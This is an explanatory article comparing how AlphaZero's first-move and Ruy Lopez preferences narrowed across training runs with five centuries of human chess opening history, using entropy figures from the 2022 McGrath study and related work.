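# How AlphaZero's chess opening preferences developed in training, compared with human opening history

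## AlphaZero, chess openings and the 2022 study

AlphaZero is a chess program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the game only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) tracked which opening moves its neural network favoured during training and compared them with five centuries of recorded human games. The network started with all twenty possible first moves about equally likely and gradually narrowed them down. Almost all of the earliest recorded human games opened with 1. e4, and first moves became more varied over time.

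### Chess moves and openings

Chess players write moves in algebraic notation. Columns are lettered a to h from White's left, and rows are numbered 1 to 8 from White's side, so every square has a name such as e4. A capital letter stands for the piece that moves. It is the initial of the piece's English name, except that a knight is N because the king already has K. Pawn moves have no piece letter. "1. e4" means that White's first move puts a pawn on e4, and "1. Nf3" means that it puts a knight on f3. Black's reply follows under the same number, as in 1. e4 e5. When a Black move is written alone, dots replace White's move, as in 3… a6. A ply is one move by one player, so 1. e4 e5 is two plies. White has twenty legal first moves, because each of the eight pawns can go forward one or two squares and each of the two knights can jump to two squares.

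The opening is the first phase of a chess game. An opening is also a named sequence of moves that players have worked out for this phase, such as the Ruy Lopez (1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5), named after the Spanish author of a 1561 chess book. Opening theory is the accumulated human knowledge of which first moves and replies are good. It extends past move 30 in some lines, and professionals study it throughout their careers.

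A player's choice of opening reflects what they value. In the King's Gambit (1. e4 e5 2. f4), White offers a pawn for a quick attack, which makes sense only to a player who values attacking chances above a small loss of material. The opening was popular in the nineteenth century. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020), AlphaZero played 1,000 fast games against itself from this opening. The results suggested a substantial advantage for Black, although most games still ended in draws when the program had more time. The moves 1. Nf3 and 1. c4 instead suit a player who is content to control the centre from a distance without immediately filling it with pawns, an idea that became respectable only in the early twentieth century.

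McGrath and colleagues argue that the choice of opening depends on how much players implicitly value things like space, material, king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), and that advances in human understanding have historically shown up as changes in opening style. They studied AlphaZero's openings because, by analogy, a shift in its preferences should indicate that it assesses positions differently. They also wanted to know whether there is one natural order for acquiring chess knowledge, or several.

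### How AlphaZero learns

Earlier chess programs scored positions with formulas that experts wrote by hand. Stockfish, the leading program of that type at the time, added up terms for features such as material, mobility, king safety and pawn structure, and searched tens of millions of positions a second. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) replaced the formulas with a single neural network and gave their program, AlphaZero, no knowledge of chess beyond the rules.

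The network takes in a position, together with the seven positions before it and details such as whether each side may still castle. It has two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $s$ is the position and $\theta$ is the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The first output, $\mathbf{p}$, is the prior, which gives a probability for each possible move. The program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the rest, so in the starting position the prior divides 100% among the twenty legal moves. The second output, $v$, is the value, an estimate of the game's outcome between −1 (a certain loss for the side to move) and +1 (a certain win).

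Training starts from random parameters. The prior is initially close to even and the value estimate is useless, so the first games are nearly random.

Before each move in a game, the program improves on the prior by search. The method, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), runs a series of simulated continuations from the current position. At each step a simulation goes to a move that combines a high prior probability, good values in earlier simulations and few visits so far. The share of visits that each move has received by the end gives a second set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. Suppose the prior gives a move only 3%, but the positions that follow from it look good to the network. Later simulations will return to that move, its visits will pile up, and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ might end up giving it 30%. The search has found something that the prior missed. (It can work in the other direction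 too, when a move that looks natural loses a piece two plies later.)

The program chooses the moves for both sides this way until the game ends. The rules then determine the result $z$, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Early in training, this result is the only trustworthy information in the system, because the value estimates that guide the search are still noise.

Positions from these games go into a store, each with the search probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and the final result $z$. Training draws batches of positions from the store and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

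$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the value is far from the actual result. The second is large when the prior gives little probability to moves that the search favoured. The third penalizes large parameters, and the constant $c$ sets the strength of that penalty. Newer versions of the network then generate new games. The search in these games starts from a better prior and better values, so it produces better targets for the next round of training.

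The loss does not reward resemblance to human play, and the training data contains no human games, so any overlap with opening theory has to come from the rules of chess and the learning procedure. Silver and colleagues found early evidence of such overlap when they examined the twelve openings that people had played most often in an online database (more than 100,000 times each). AlphaZero had discovered all twelve on its own and played each frequently in self-play. That first chess run lasted 700,000 training steps and 44 million games, which took about nine hours on specialised hardware. The resulting program lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish.

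### Training settings in the 2022 study

McGrath and colleagues trained new networks for the study and saved copies, called checkpoints, during training. Each run lasted one million training steps, which they describe as arbitrary and slightly longer than the original AlphaZero's run. The network had 20 residual blocks, which are layers that each add a correction to the output of the layer before. Each step used a batch of 4,096 positions drawn from a store of the latest one million, with at most 30 positions from any one game. Every 1,000 steps, the system replaced the networks generating the games with newer ones, so between replacements the network in training learned from games played by a slightly older version of itself.

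The preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), gives several more settings that the main text of the journal article omits. The search ran 800 simulations per move. For the first 30 plies, the program chose its moves at random in proportion to the search's probabilities, so a move with a 10% probability was played about one time in ten. It also mixed random noise into the prior at the start of each search, so that it still gave some attention to moves with a very low prior. A resignation rule ended games early when one side was almost certain to lose.

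The random draws and the noise matter a good deal for a study of openings. Thirty plies is fifteen moves by each side, which is most or all of the opening, so the network learned its openings from games that were deliberately randomized in that phase. Without this randomness, the program might settle on one line early and never try the others. But it also means that the network learned which openings do well in fast games between players who sometimes choose a second-best move. McGrath and colleagues make this point when they warn against overinterpreting the network's late preference for 1. d4. The noise probably also has a smaller effect. It sends some visits to poor moves, and because the prior is trained to imitate the visits, it may keep a little probability on those moves.

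### What the prior measures

All of the study's opening results come directly from the prior, with the search switched off. The figures therefore show the network's initial move preferences, not the move the full program would play after searching. Tomašev and colleagues describe the prior as a weighted list of candidate moves for the search to consider. The nearest human equivalent is probably the handful of moves that come to a strong player's mind on first seeing a position.

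The moves AlphaZero's prior favours can differ greatly from the moves it plays, because the prior comes from a single evaluation of the position. In its match games against Stockfish, with a minute for each move, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, or nearly five million per move. After that many evaluations, it can choose a move with a modest prior. However, training keeps adjusting the prior toward the search results, and every game begins from the starting position, so a well-trained prior should be a fair guide to first moves in particular. But the prior is a guide to the results of an 800-simulation search, and a longer search could lead to a different move.

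The prior still suits the study because it shows what the network has learned without the added calculation of search. It also gives an exact probability for every legal move at every checkpoint, without the need to play thousands of games. No such measure exists for the human players, only a record of the moves they played. The study therefore compares AlphaZero's move probabilities before search with moves that humans chose after varying amounts of thought and preparation.

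### Entropy and the effective number of moves

To put a number on narrowing and broadening, the study uses entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. If the possible moves have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where a move of zero probability contributes nothing. If one move is certain, $H = 0$. If all twenty first moves are equally likely, each has probability 1/20 and the sum comes to $\log_2 20 \approx 4.32$ bits, the highest value that the first move allows. AlphaZero's first-move entropy starts at this ceiling and falls, while the human figure starts close to zero and rises.

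Entropy in bits is easier to picture when converted back into moves. The effective number of moves, $2^H$, is the number of equally likely moves that would have the same entropy. For the even prior, it is $2^{4.32}$, or 20. If players chose 1. e4 nine times in ten and 1. d4 otherwise, the entropy would be 0.47 bits and the effective number about 1.4, which is below two because they strongly favour 1. e4. Tomašev and colleagues used the same conversion (with natural logarithms, which give the same answer) to define the number of candidate moves in a position. Over the first 20 plies of standard chess, their trained prior had an entropy equivalent to about four moves per ply, compared with about 26 if every legal move were equally likely.

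Entropy does not depend on which moves the probabilities belong to. A network that always opened 1. e4 and one that always opened 1. a3, a passive move at the edge of the board, would both have zero entropy. A fall in entropy therefore shows that a network has become more selective, but one has to look at the moves themselves to see whether its choices are sensible or similar to people's.

### The paper's evidence and its two versions

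Opening preferences are one of several kinds of evidence in the paper. For the human side, McGrath and colleagues used the game database of ChessBase, a chess software company, whose earliest games date from the fifteenth century. They also repeated AlphaZero's training from different random starting points, called seeds, to see which preferences came back. A November 2021 ChessBase article describes this as a way to "replay history". Nobody can do this with the human record, because people developed opening theory only once, with each generation building on the last.

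The remaining evidence concerns what the network had learned when its openings changed. Linear probes test whether a weighted sum of the network's internal activations at each checkpoint can predict human chess concepts such as material or king safety. Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and one of the paper's authors, studied games between checkpoints of a single run and described how the play differed. He did this before seeing the other results, so the probe findings could not have influenced his account.

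Most of the researchers worked at DeepMind or elsewhere in Google, and some of the team had helped build AlphaZero. They have put their opening data online but not AlphaZero's code or trained networks, which they say would be technically infeasible to share. Outsiders can therefore inspect the published preferences but cannot check them by rerunning the same system.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* first appeared as a preprint on 17 November 2021 and was revised twice, the last time in August 2022. The journal *PNAS* published the article on 14 November 2022, with Martin Wattenberg as an additional author. The preprint is still useful for the training settings and for results from individual runs. Where the two versions differ, the *PNAS* article takes precedence as the version of record.

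## First moves in training and in five centuries of recorded games

### The human games

In the preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues describe how they chose human games from the ChessBase Mega Database. Few games survive from the first centuries of modern chess. The researchers used all 135 that the database has from before 1800, the earliest from Valencia in 1475. They added 1,175 games from 1800 to 1850, 9,615 from 1850 to 1900, and roughly 10,000 per decade from the twentieth century onward. Before 1970 they drew these twentieth-century games at random from those that lasted at least 20 moves. After 1970 they took the games of the players with the highest Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, which the World Chess Federation adopted that year.

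The sample therefore changes over time, from whatever games happened to survive to games by elite professionals, who in recent decades have also prepared with computers. According to the preprint, the average quality of the games differs between periods, but all of them belong to the progress of human understanding. That is a reasonable defence of using the sample to study what people played, but a weaker one for studying how people learn, because the sample contains few learners.

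### First-move entropy at the start and the end

Nearly all the games from before 1800 open with 1. e4, and their first-move entropy is 0.33 bits. A 94% to 6% split between two moves would give the same figure:

$$-0.94\log_2 0.94 - 0.06\log_2 0.06 \approx 0.33$$

In a sample of 135 games, that would leave about eight that began some other way. In the early twentieth century, 1. d4, 1. c4 and 1. Nf3 all became more popular. By the end of that century, the entropy of first moves in top-level play had reached 1.87 bits.

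AlphaZero's figures come from three networks trained from different seeds. All three began at the maximum of 4.32 bits, and after a million training steps they had fallen to 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits.

| First moves | Entropy (bits) | Effective number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after training, first run | 2.76 | 6.8 |
| AlphaZero after training, second run | 2.81 | 7.0 |
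| AlphaZero after training, third run | 3.02 | 8.1 |
| AlphaZero after training, mean entropy | 2.86 | 7.3 |
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top-level human games, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

According to the preprint, early human players relied mainly on one first move and branched out from it later, while AlphaZero explored several moves at once. Late in training, its prior shifted to a marked preference for 1. d4.

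AlphaZero's range of first moves narrowed a great deal in training, but it still ended up with about twice as many effective first moves as modern top players. The human range widened over five centuries of recorded games, so the gap between the two shrank from 4 bits at the start to 1 bit at the end.

This may be why another study, *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, treats the same result as agreement. It cites AlphaZero as a case where a machine arrived at the first moves humans prefer (1. d4, 1. e4, 1. Nf3 and 1. c4) in roughly the human proportions. The entropy figures make the claim about proportions hard to accept. Four moves alone can give at most 2 bits of entropy, which happens when all four are equally likely. To reach 2.76 bits, the lowest of the three results, a network must put at least 12% of its probability on the other sixteen moves, and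 to reach 3.02 bits it must put at least 17% there.

Human players hardly use those sixteen moves. In *How chess openings rose and fell, 1850 to 2026*, Olson (2026) puts the shares since the 1970s at about 43% for 1. e4, 37% for 1. d4, 11% for 1. Nf3 and 7% for 1. c4, which leaves 2% for everything else. These shares have an entropy of about 1.8 bits, close to the 1.87 for top-level play. If AlphaZero divided its probability among the four main moves as people do, it would need to give about a fifth of the total to the other sixteen to reach its mean of 2.86 bits. Its overall distribution therefore differs from the human one, though the proportions among the main moves could still be similar.

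### Do the paths really run in opposite directions?

Much of the contrast comes from the starting points. The untrained network spreads its probability evenly because its parameters are random, so the even spread isn't evidence of what it prefers. Its entropy started at the maximum and had to fall if the network learned anything about first moves. The human figure started at 0.33 bits and had almost no room to fall. Training did determine how far the network narrowed and which moves it kept.

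The final entropy also depends partly on the self-play settings. According to the preprint, every first move keeps some probability because self-play includes noise and random move choice. More noise would probably have raised the final entropy. This weakens the finding that AlphaZero plays a greater diversity of moves than people, since the extra bit of entropy could come largely from probability that the noise keeps on poor moves. The noise doesn't undermine the finding that AlphaZero's choices narrowed during training, because it works against narrowing.

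The same caution applies to AlphaZero's preference for 1. d4 late in training. This preference does not show that 1. d4 is stronger than 1. e4, even though AlphaZero plays at a superhuman level.

The human sample is very small, at 135 games over four centuries, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the low early entropy. If the games were a random sample in which eight of 135 players avoided 1. e4, the true entropy would probably be between 0.2 and 0.5 bits, still far below 1.87. A bigger concern is that the sample is not random. Acher and Esnault (2016) point out in *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* that before the 1950s people recorded only games they found interesting. If early writers preferred sharp attacking games, and those games tended to begin with 1. e4, the surviving record exaggerates how uniform play was, but nobody can check this because the other games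 are lost.

The evidence is better from 1850 on. Olson (2014), in *A data-driven exploration of the evolution of chess*, used a separate collection of more than 650,000 tournament games and considered it reliable only from that year. He found the same pattern, with 1. e4 dominant in 1850, 1. d4 beginning to replace it in some players' repertoires in the 1890s, and 1. Nf3 and 1. c4 rising in the 1920s. The number of different openings that players had reached after two moves by each side grew from under 100 in 1850 to over 1,000 in 2014, but he warns that this growth may be an artefact, because the later years have far more games. Entropy is less affected by this, since very rare openings add little to it.

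In these larger collections, most of the broadening in human first moves seems to have happened between about 1890 and 1960. Before that, most recorded games began with 1. e4, and afterwards the main first moves held roughly steady shares. In Acher and Esnault's 4.78 million games, the choice of first move fluctuated between 1900 and 1960, then settled down until the data ended in 2015. Olson's shares have changed by less than 10 percentage points since the 1970s, after swings of 30 points in the first century of his data.

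This history can't be lined up with AlphaZero's training because calendar years and training steps have no common unit. The study's chart of AlphaZero's first moves also uses a logarithmic scale, which stretches out the early steps and compresses the later ones. Playing strength is a poor basis for matching the two because AlphaZero's training runs from random moves to superhuman play, and the surviving human games cover only a narrow part of that range.

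McGrath and colleagues write that the reason for this contrast "is unclear". They suggest it could reflect a fundamental difference between people and neural networks, or it could come from the data, because the human games mostly show the collective knowledge of fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's record includes its beginner phase and follows a single evolving strategy. They also call their comparison "narrow" in the preprint.

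### One network and many players

The second explanation contains two separate points, expertise and number. The one about number is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that half of all players always open 1. e4 and the other half always open 1. d4. Each player has an entropy of zero, yet the group as a whole has an entropy of 1 bit. In general,

$$H_{\text{group}} = \bar{H}_{\text{player}} + D$$

where $\bar{H}_{\text{player}}$ is the average entropy of the individual players, weighted by how many games each one played, and $D$ is a term that grows as their habits diverge. It is zero only if they all have the same habits.

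The human figures in the study are all values of $H_{\text{group}}$. The rise from 0.33 to 1.87 bits could mean that individual players widened their repertoires, that players came to differ more from one another, or both. AlphaZero's figures describe one network at a time, so they contain no between-player term $D$. The closest human equivalent would be one person's repertoire, followed from their first games onward.

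In *Quantifying human performance in chess* (2023), Chowdhary, Iacopini and Battiston analysed 123 million blitz games (fast games, typically with three or five minutes per player) played by nearly a million people on the website Lichess from 2013 to 2016. They used entropy to measure how varied each player's first moves with White were, and sorted the players into four equal groups by rating. The lowest-rated group, whom they call beginners, used a more varied set of first moves than stronger players, while experts tended to stick to a usual one.

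They also compared the first, second and third thousand games of players with at least 3,000 games. The diversity of both first moves and named openings fell over time, so individual players narrowed their choices with experience, as AlphaZero did. This fits well with the idea that the contrast between AlphaZero and human history comes from comparing one learner with a whole population. It also makes the contrast hard to attribute to a basic difference between people and networks.

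The match is only partial. The "beginners" are the lowest quarter of regular players (the ratings leave out everyone's first 100 games), so none of them resembles a network that knows nothing. People also seem to narrow their openings differently. Training pushes AlphaZero's prior toward the moves its search favours, whereas many Lichess players won less often with their favourite opening than with one they played less, and this was more common among experts than among beginners. People may narrow partly for convenience, since Chowdhary and colleagues suggest that a small repertoire lets a player rely on memory, which saves time and mental effort.

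The pattern reverses deeper in the opening. When Chowdhary and colleagues counted the variations within each opening separately, experts were the most diverse group. White players in the lowest group also faced the least varied replies to most of the common first moves. Transposition, reaching the same position by a different order of moves, may be part of the explanation. A strong player can open 1. Nf3 every time and still steer the game into many openings. First-move entropy doesn't measure this variety in people, and probably doesn't in AlphaZero either.

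### Copying and fashion

If individual players narrow their choices with experience, something else must explain why the population's choices broadened. Players learn from each other's games and also try to surprise each other. In *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess*, Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman (2023) studied these influences in 3.45 million games from 1971 to 2019 between players rated 2000 or higher.

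Their model starts from simple copying, in which players choose each move about as often as others chose it the year before. It then lets three other influences change the outcome. For a given position, the expected share of move $i$ in the next year is proportional to

$$x_i \, f_i\!\left(\frac{x_i}{N}\right) e^{\boldsymbol{\beta}_i \cdot \mathbf{y}_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of games with that move this year, out of $N$ games that reached the position. The factor $f_i$ depends on how common the move already is. The vector $\mathbf{y}_i$ contains the move's average result among all players, its average result among the top 50, and how often the top 50 play it. The vector $\boldsymbol{\beta}_i$ contains their weights. If $f_i$ is the same constant for every move and the weights are all zero, only copying remains and the expected shares do not change.

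The researchers fitted this model to three positions and found a different influence in each:

- After 1. d4, the two main replies, 1… d5 and 1… Nf6, tended to gain ground when they were rare and lose it when they were common. For 1… d5, the effect was worth up to 1.9 percentage points from one year to the next.
- In the Caro-Kann Defence (1. e4 c6 2. d4 d5), players gradually gave up 3. exd5, and its poor results appear to have been one of the reasons.
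- In the Najdorf variation of the Sicilian Defence, which begins with 1. e4 c5, the move 6. h3 spread after the top 50 players had done well with it.

The first of these results, a bias against popular moves, would help keep several options in use even if none were objectively better. A less common move is useful because the opponent may not have prepared for it. Self-play offers no such advantage, since the same network chooses the moves for both sides.

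However, Lappo and colleagues did not fit the model to White's first move. They report that each move's share stayed mostly constant throughout the period, and suggest that a large change would need an innovation, which is hardly possible so early in the game. Their data also begin after most of the broadening had happened. The model therefore shows how fashion works in modern chess, and one can only infer that something similar happened around 1900. It also cannot distinguish imitation from study. If a grandmaster wins with 6. h3 and others adopt the move after checking it with a computer, the data would look the same as if they had copied it without checking.

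For the earlier period, Lappo and colleagues rely on chess histories. In the eighteenth century, players admired a stylish win and rarely opened with the queen's pawn. Some considered it ungentlemanly to decline a gambit (an offer of material). By the world championship match of 1927, taste had changed so much that almost every game was a Queen's Gambit Declined, which begins 1. d4 d5 2. c4 e6. The hypermodern school introduced the idea of controlling the centre from a distance after the First World War. If this account is right, the early dominance of 1. e4 reflects manners and taste as well as players' understanding of chess, so the low starting figure is a poor measure of early human knowledge, just as the even prior is a poor measure of AlphaZero's preferences.

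### Openings since the arrival of neural engines

People have since begun preparing with neural-network chess programs, so the human record is no longer independent of programs like AlphaZero. Olson's figures show little effect on first moves. The changes he describes come further into the game, where different lines of the Sicilian and the Indian defences (replies to 1. d4 that begin with 1… Nf6) have come into fashion.

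Results have changed more clearly. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, compared 3.9 million tournament games from before and after September 2020, when the free program Stockfish first included a neural network. The share of draws rose from about 24% to 28%, even between the same pairs of players. They think better preparation at all levels is a likely cause, but they had no record of the moves, so they could not test whether players had also converged on the same openings. In a survey in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60% of respondents agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened differences in players' styles, but this measures opinion, and style covers much more than the opening.

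In Go, the diversity of human openings peaked in the early 1980s and was already falling before any program could beat the best players, according to *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review that draws on four centuries of recorded games. The decline came as a few large groups of players replaced many small ones. Superhuman programs then caused only a modest and brief disruption.

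## What repeats and what changes when AlphaZero is trained again

Human opening history happened only once, so it cannot show which developments the rules of chess made likely and which were accidents. Nenad Tomašev, a co-author of the 2022 study, discussed this problem with the journalist Peter Doggers in *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*. He asked whether chess theory would develop the same way if people could start again. Schools of thought such as hypermodernism influenced the openings of their time, and he wondered whether some of their ideas are easier for the human mind to grasp. People can only guess at the answer, so Tomašev proposed retraining AlphaZero many times and using it "as a Petri dish for this question".

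The runs differ only in the seed and the random draws that follow, so a preference that appears in only some of them must be partly due to chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a preference that appears in every run, but the cause could still be the training method rather than chess itself. Tomašev concluded that there is some stability across runs, but that it is "by no means absolute".

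### When the standard openings appear

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues found that the network's prior over first moves stays roughly even for the first 25,000 training steps. The network then adopts 1. e4 and 1. d4 within a period of about 30,000 steps. The change for 1. e4 alone takes about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the run.

White's second move after 1. e4 e5 settles in the same period. The network first learns to favour both 2. d4 and 2. Nf3, then drops 2. d4 almost as quickly and keeps 2. Nf3 as its standard move. Human players also prefer 2. Nf3. The trouble with 2. d4 is that after 2… exd4 3. Qxd4, 3… Nc6 brings out a knight and attacks White's queen at the same time.

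For Black's replies to 1. e4, the researchers added up the probabilities of four standard moves: 1… c5 (the Sicilian Defence), 1… c6 (the Caro-Kann), 1… e5 and 1… e6 (the French). Black has twenty legal replies, so these four start with 20% of the prior. By 60,000 steps they have 80%. A later shift from one of these moves to another would not change the total.

Most of the change in opening preferences happens between steps 25,000 and 60,000, which is 3.5% of the run. The network then refines its openings over hundreds of thousands of steps. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero needed about 300,000 steps to overtake Stockfish in the original chess run. If the later runs improved at a similar pace, they adopted the standard openings long before they could beat the best programs of the time.

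The evidence that every run follows this course is uneven. The study's main chart shows first moves narrowing in three seeds. The supplementary charts in the preprint cover four seeds, for the starting position and for positions from the Ruy Lopez, the French and the Caro-Kann. They do not cover White's second move after 1. e4 e5 or the combined share of Black's four replies, so the brief rise of 2. d4 could be specific to one run. They also include only moves that people have played at least once, which makes comparison with human theory easier but would hide an opening that a network favoured and no human had tried.

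### What the timing depends on

McGrath and colleagues caution that their conclusions depend on the training settings. They chose the settings that had produced the strongest version of AlphaZero and did not examine weaker versions. The standard openings would appear at a different training step, they write, if the system changed how often it replaced the networks that generate its games.

They do rule out one simple explanation for the long wait. At the start, the system fills its store with a million positions from completely random games, and the network might have to work through these before it could learn anything about openings. But each step uses 4,096 positions, so the random ones run out after about

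$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{4{,}096} \approx 244 \text{ steps.}$$

The standard openings begin to appear a hundred times later. By then the system has replaced the game-generating networks 25 times.

This argument is convincing, but it doesn't explain what does start the change. In its first 25,000 steps, the network trains on about 100 million sampled positions, and it presumably has to learn what makes a position good before it can prefer one opening to another. The period of rapid adoption coincides with a sharp improvement in how well probes can predict chess concepts from the network's activations. The order of events therefore seems more likely than the step numbers to carry over to other training settings.

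The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, also changes during the run. It starts at 0.2 and falls to a tenth of its previous value after 100,000, 300,000, 500,000 and 700,000 steps. This schedule may help preferences shift quickly early on, when the rate is high, and stay in place later.

### The Ruy Lopez in four runs

McGrath and colleagues found many openings in which AlphaZero's preferences differ from run to run, but describe only one in detail. In the Ruy Lopez, White's third move, 3. Bb5, attacks the knight that defends Black's pawn on e5. Black can attack the bishop with 3… a6, the traditional reply, or attack White's pawn on e4 with 3… Nf6, the Berlin Defence. Many players today consider the two equally good. The researchers recorded the prior for these moves in four networks after a million training steps. The first three networks also appear in the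 earlier table of first-move entropy.

| Black's third move | First run | Second run | Third run | Fourth run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3… Nf6 (Berlin Defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% | 48.7% |
| 3… a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% | 45.4% |
| 3… Bc5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

Two networks strongly prefer the Berlin and two strongly prefer 3… a6. The first and second networks prefer different moves, even though their first-move entropy is almost the same. Because the runs differ only by chance, McGrath and colleagues take the split as support for the human view that neither move gives a definite advantage. This is reasonable, because if one move were clearly better, the search should have found it in all four runs. But four runs are too few to say how often AlphaZero would choose the Berlin, and the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 7% and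 93%.

Human players took much longer to accept the Berlin, which they regarded for many years as somewhat passive and slightly worse than 3… a6. Doggers recounts that this changed after Vladimir Kramnik used it successfully against Garry Kasparov in their 2000 world championship match. The Berlin then became fashionable at the top level, and players analyzed in great depth the endgame it often leads to.

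The preprint contrasts this slow acceptance with a run in which AlphaZero came to prefer the Berlin quickly, once it had mastered the basics of the game. The change came after around 100,000 steps, close to the first cut in the learning rate, though the timing may be a coincidence. The contrast holds for only two of the four networks. The other two ended up preferring the older human move, so a reader who saw only those runs might conclude that AlphaZero agreed with traditional theory. The Berlin was a natural example for a study that Kramnik helped to write, but it was not chosen at random from AlphaZero's preferences, and one example cannot show how common such splits are.

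### Four decided networks can look like an undecided group

Each of the four networks gives at least 85% to one of the two moves. The averages in the table, 48.7% and 45.4%, are close because the networks differ in which move they favour.

Entropy shows how much of the variety comes from disagreement between the networks. Counting all moves other than the three in the table as a single option, the four networks have an average entropy of 0.63 bits, equivalent to about 1.6 equally likely moves. The averaged probabilities have an entropy of 1.30 bits, or about 2.5 moves. In the formula for group entropy,

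$$1.30 \approx 0.63 + 0.67,$$

so slightly more than half of the group's entropy comes from differences between networks.

The human figures mix players in the same way, so a single network can look more rigid than the human record even if it is no more rigid than an individual player. A large group of networks could fairly be compared with a population of players, but four networks are too few.

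The table also shows a limit to the finding that AlphaZero plays a greater variety of moves than humans do. That finding concerns the first move, where each network spreads its probability widely. McGrath and colleagues point out that the networks develop a strong preference between 3… Nf6 and 3… a6 early in training, although the variety in first moves might suggest a more even division.

### Why a network might settle on one of two equal moves

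A likely reason lies in how the search and the prior affect each other. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives the selection rule for a recent program of the AlphaZero type. At each step, the search follows the move $a$ with the highest

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average value found after that move, $P(a)$ is its prior, $N(a)$ is its number of visits, $N$ is the total number of visits and $c$ is a constant, 1.5 in Braun's program.

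If two moves have exactly the same value, a search using this rule visits them roughly in proportion to their priors. Priors of 70% and 30% lead to about 70% and 30% of the visits, so training on those visits changes the priors little. A preference that arose by chance can therefore persist.

A very small advantage can grow into a strong preference as training repeats. Suppose one move has a value 0.02 higher than the other, which equals one percentage point of expected score. With 800 simulations, Braun's constant and an even prior, the search gives the better move about 59% of the visits. If training moved the prior to match and the gap in value stayed the same, the next search would give that move about 67%, and repeating the process would raise its share to about 75%.

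This simplified calculation is not a result from the AlphaZero study. It leaves out the noise in self-play, which pulls the prior back toward an even spread, and it moves the prior more abruptly than real training does. It also doesn't explain why the advantage would favour different moves in different runs. A network that happens to play the Berlin more often may get more practice in the resulting positions, play them better and so give them a higher value. The preference would then be partly self-reinforcing. Comparing the values that the four networks assign to both moves throughout training would help to test this.

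### The Berlin in earlier AlphaZero studies

In the earlier *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero on standard chess and on nine variants with altered rules. They reported that in standard chess it strongly preferred the Berlin, and they likened this to the human consensus that the Berlin endgame is solid. Their training settings were similar to those of the 2022 study. The four later runs show that with another seed, AlphaZero could have preferred 3… a6.

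Some of the 2020 study's other numbers may depend on the seed too. The study estimated how many different continuations are plausible under the prior over the 20 plies after White's first move. In standard chess, the estimate was about 20 billion after 1. e4 and about 6.75 trillion after 1. Nf3, more than 300 times as many. The researchers concluded that play after 1. e4 is much more forcing. A strong preference for one defence reduces this count, and a network that preferred 3… a6 might give a different figure. The difference between 1. e4 and 1. Nf3 is large enough that it may well appear with other seeds, but testing this would require repeated training runs under the same rules.

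The original 2017 network also played the Berlin. Silver and colleagues published ten of its games against Stockfish, and it chose this defence in both of the games it played as Black. Since the ten games were selected from its wins, they are weak evidence of how often it would choose the Berlin.

### Other records of openings during training

That 2017 paper also plotted how often each of twelve popular human openings appeared in self-play during training. The chess writer Albert Silver (not David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work) described the plots in *The future is here* (2017). The French Defence was popular early but declined after about two hours. The Caro-Kann lasted longer before it also faded, and by the end AlphaZero favoured the English Opening (1. c4) and the Queen's Gambit (1. d4 d5 2. c4). Two hours correspond to about 150,000 steps in that run, so the decline of the French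 fits the later period of slow refinement.

These plots show each opening's share of all self-play games, not the prior for a given position. If White opens 1. e4 in half of the games and Black answers with the French in 40% of those, the French appears in 20% of all games. If White then plays 1. e4 in only a quarter of games, the French falls to 10% even though Black's preference has not changed. The French and the Caro-Kann may therefore have faded partly because White moved away from 1. e4.

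Hobbyists have kept informal records for open programs that learn in a similar way. In *Graphs of evolution of Leela's openings*, Albert Silver (2018) shared charts of the openings that successive versions of Leela Chess Zero played. One user in the forum discussion remarked that Leela had played the Sicilian Defence for a long time, whereas AlphaZero had never favoured it. If so, this is another difference between self-taught programs, but a forum comment is weak evidence, and the two systems differ in more than their random seeds.

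For Go, 361points' *Patterns And Their Evolution Over Time In Leela-Zero Training Games* (2018) tracks corner patterns through about 110 versions of the open program Leela Zero, using up to 1,000 games from each. One common invasion of the corner was extremely rare in the first third of the versions, then quickly became popular. A way of strengthening a corner with two stones rose sharply, declined, recovered, and then declined again as a wider arrangement of the stones overtook it. One very poor invasion still appeared about once in 250,000 patterns, which the author attributes mostly to the random choice of moves early in each game. The study shows that preferences can rise and fall during self-play, but it follows only one sequence of versions, so it can't show whether the same changes would recur if the program were trained again.

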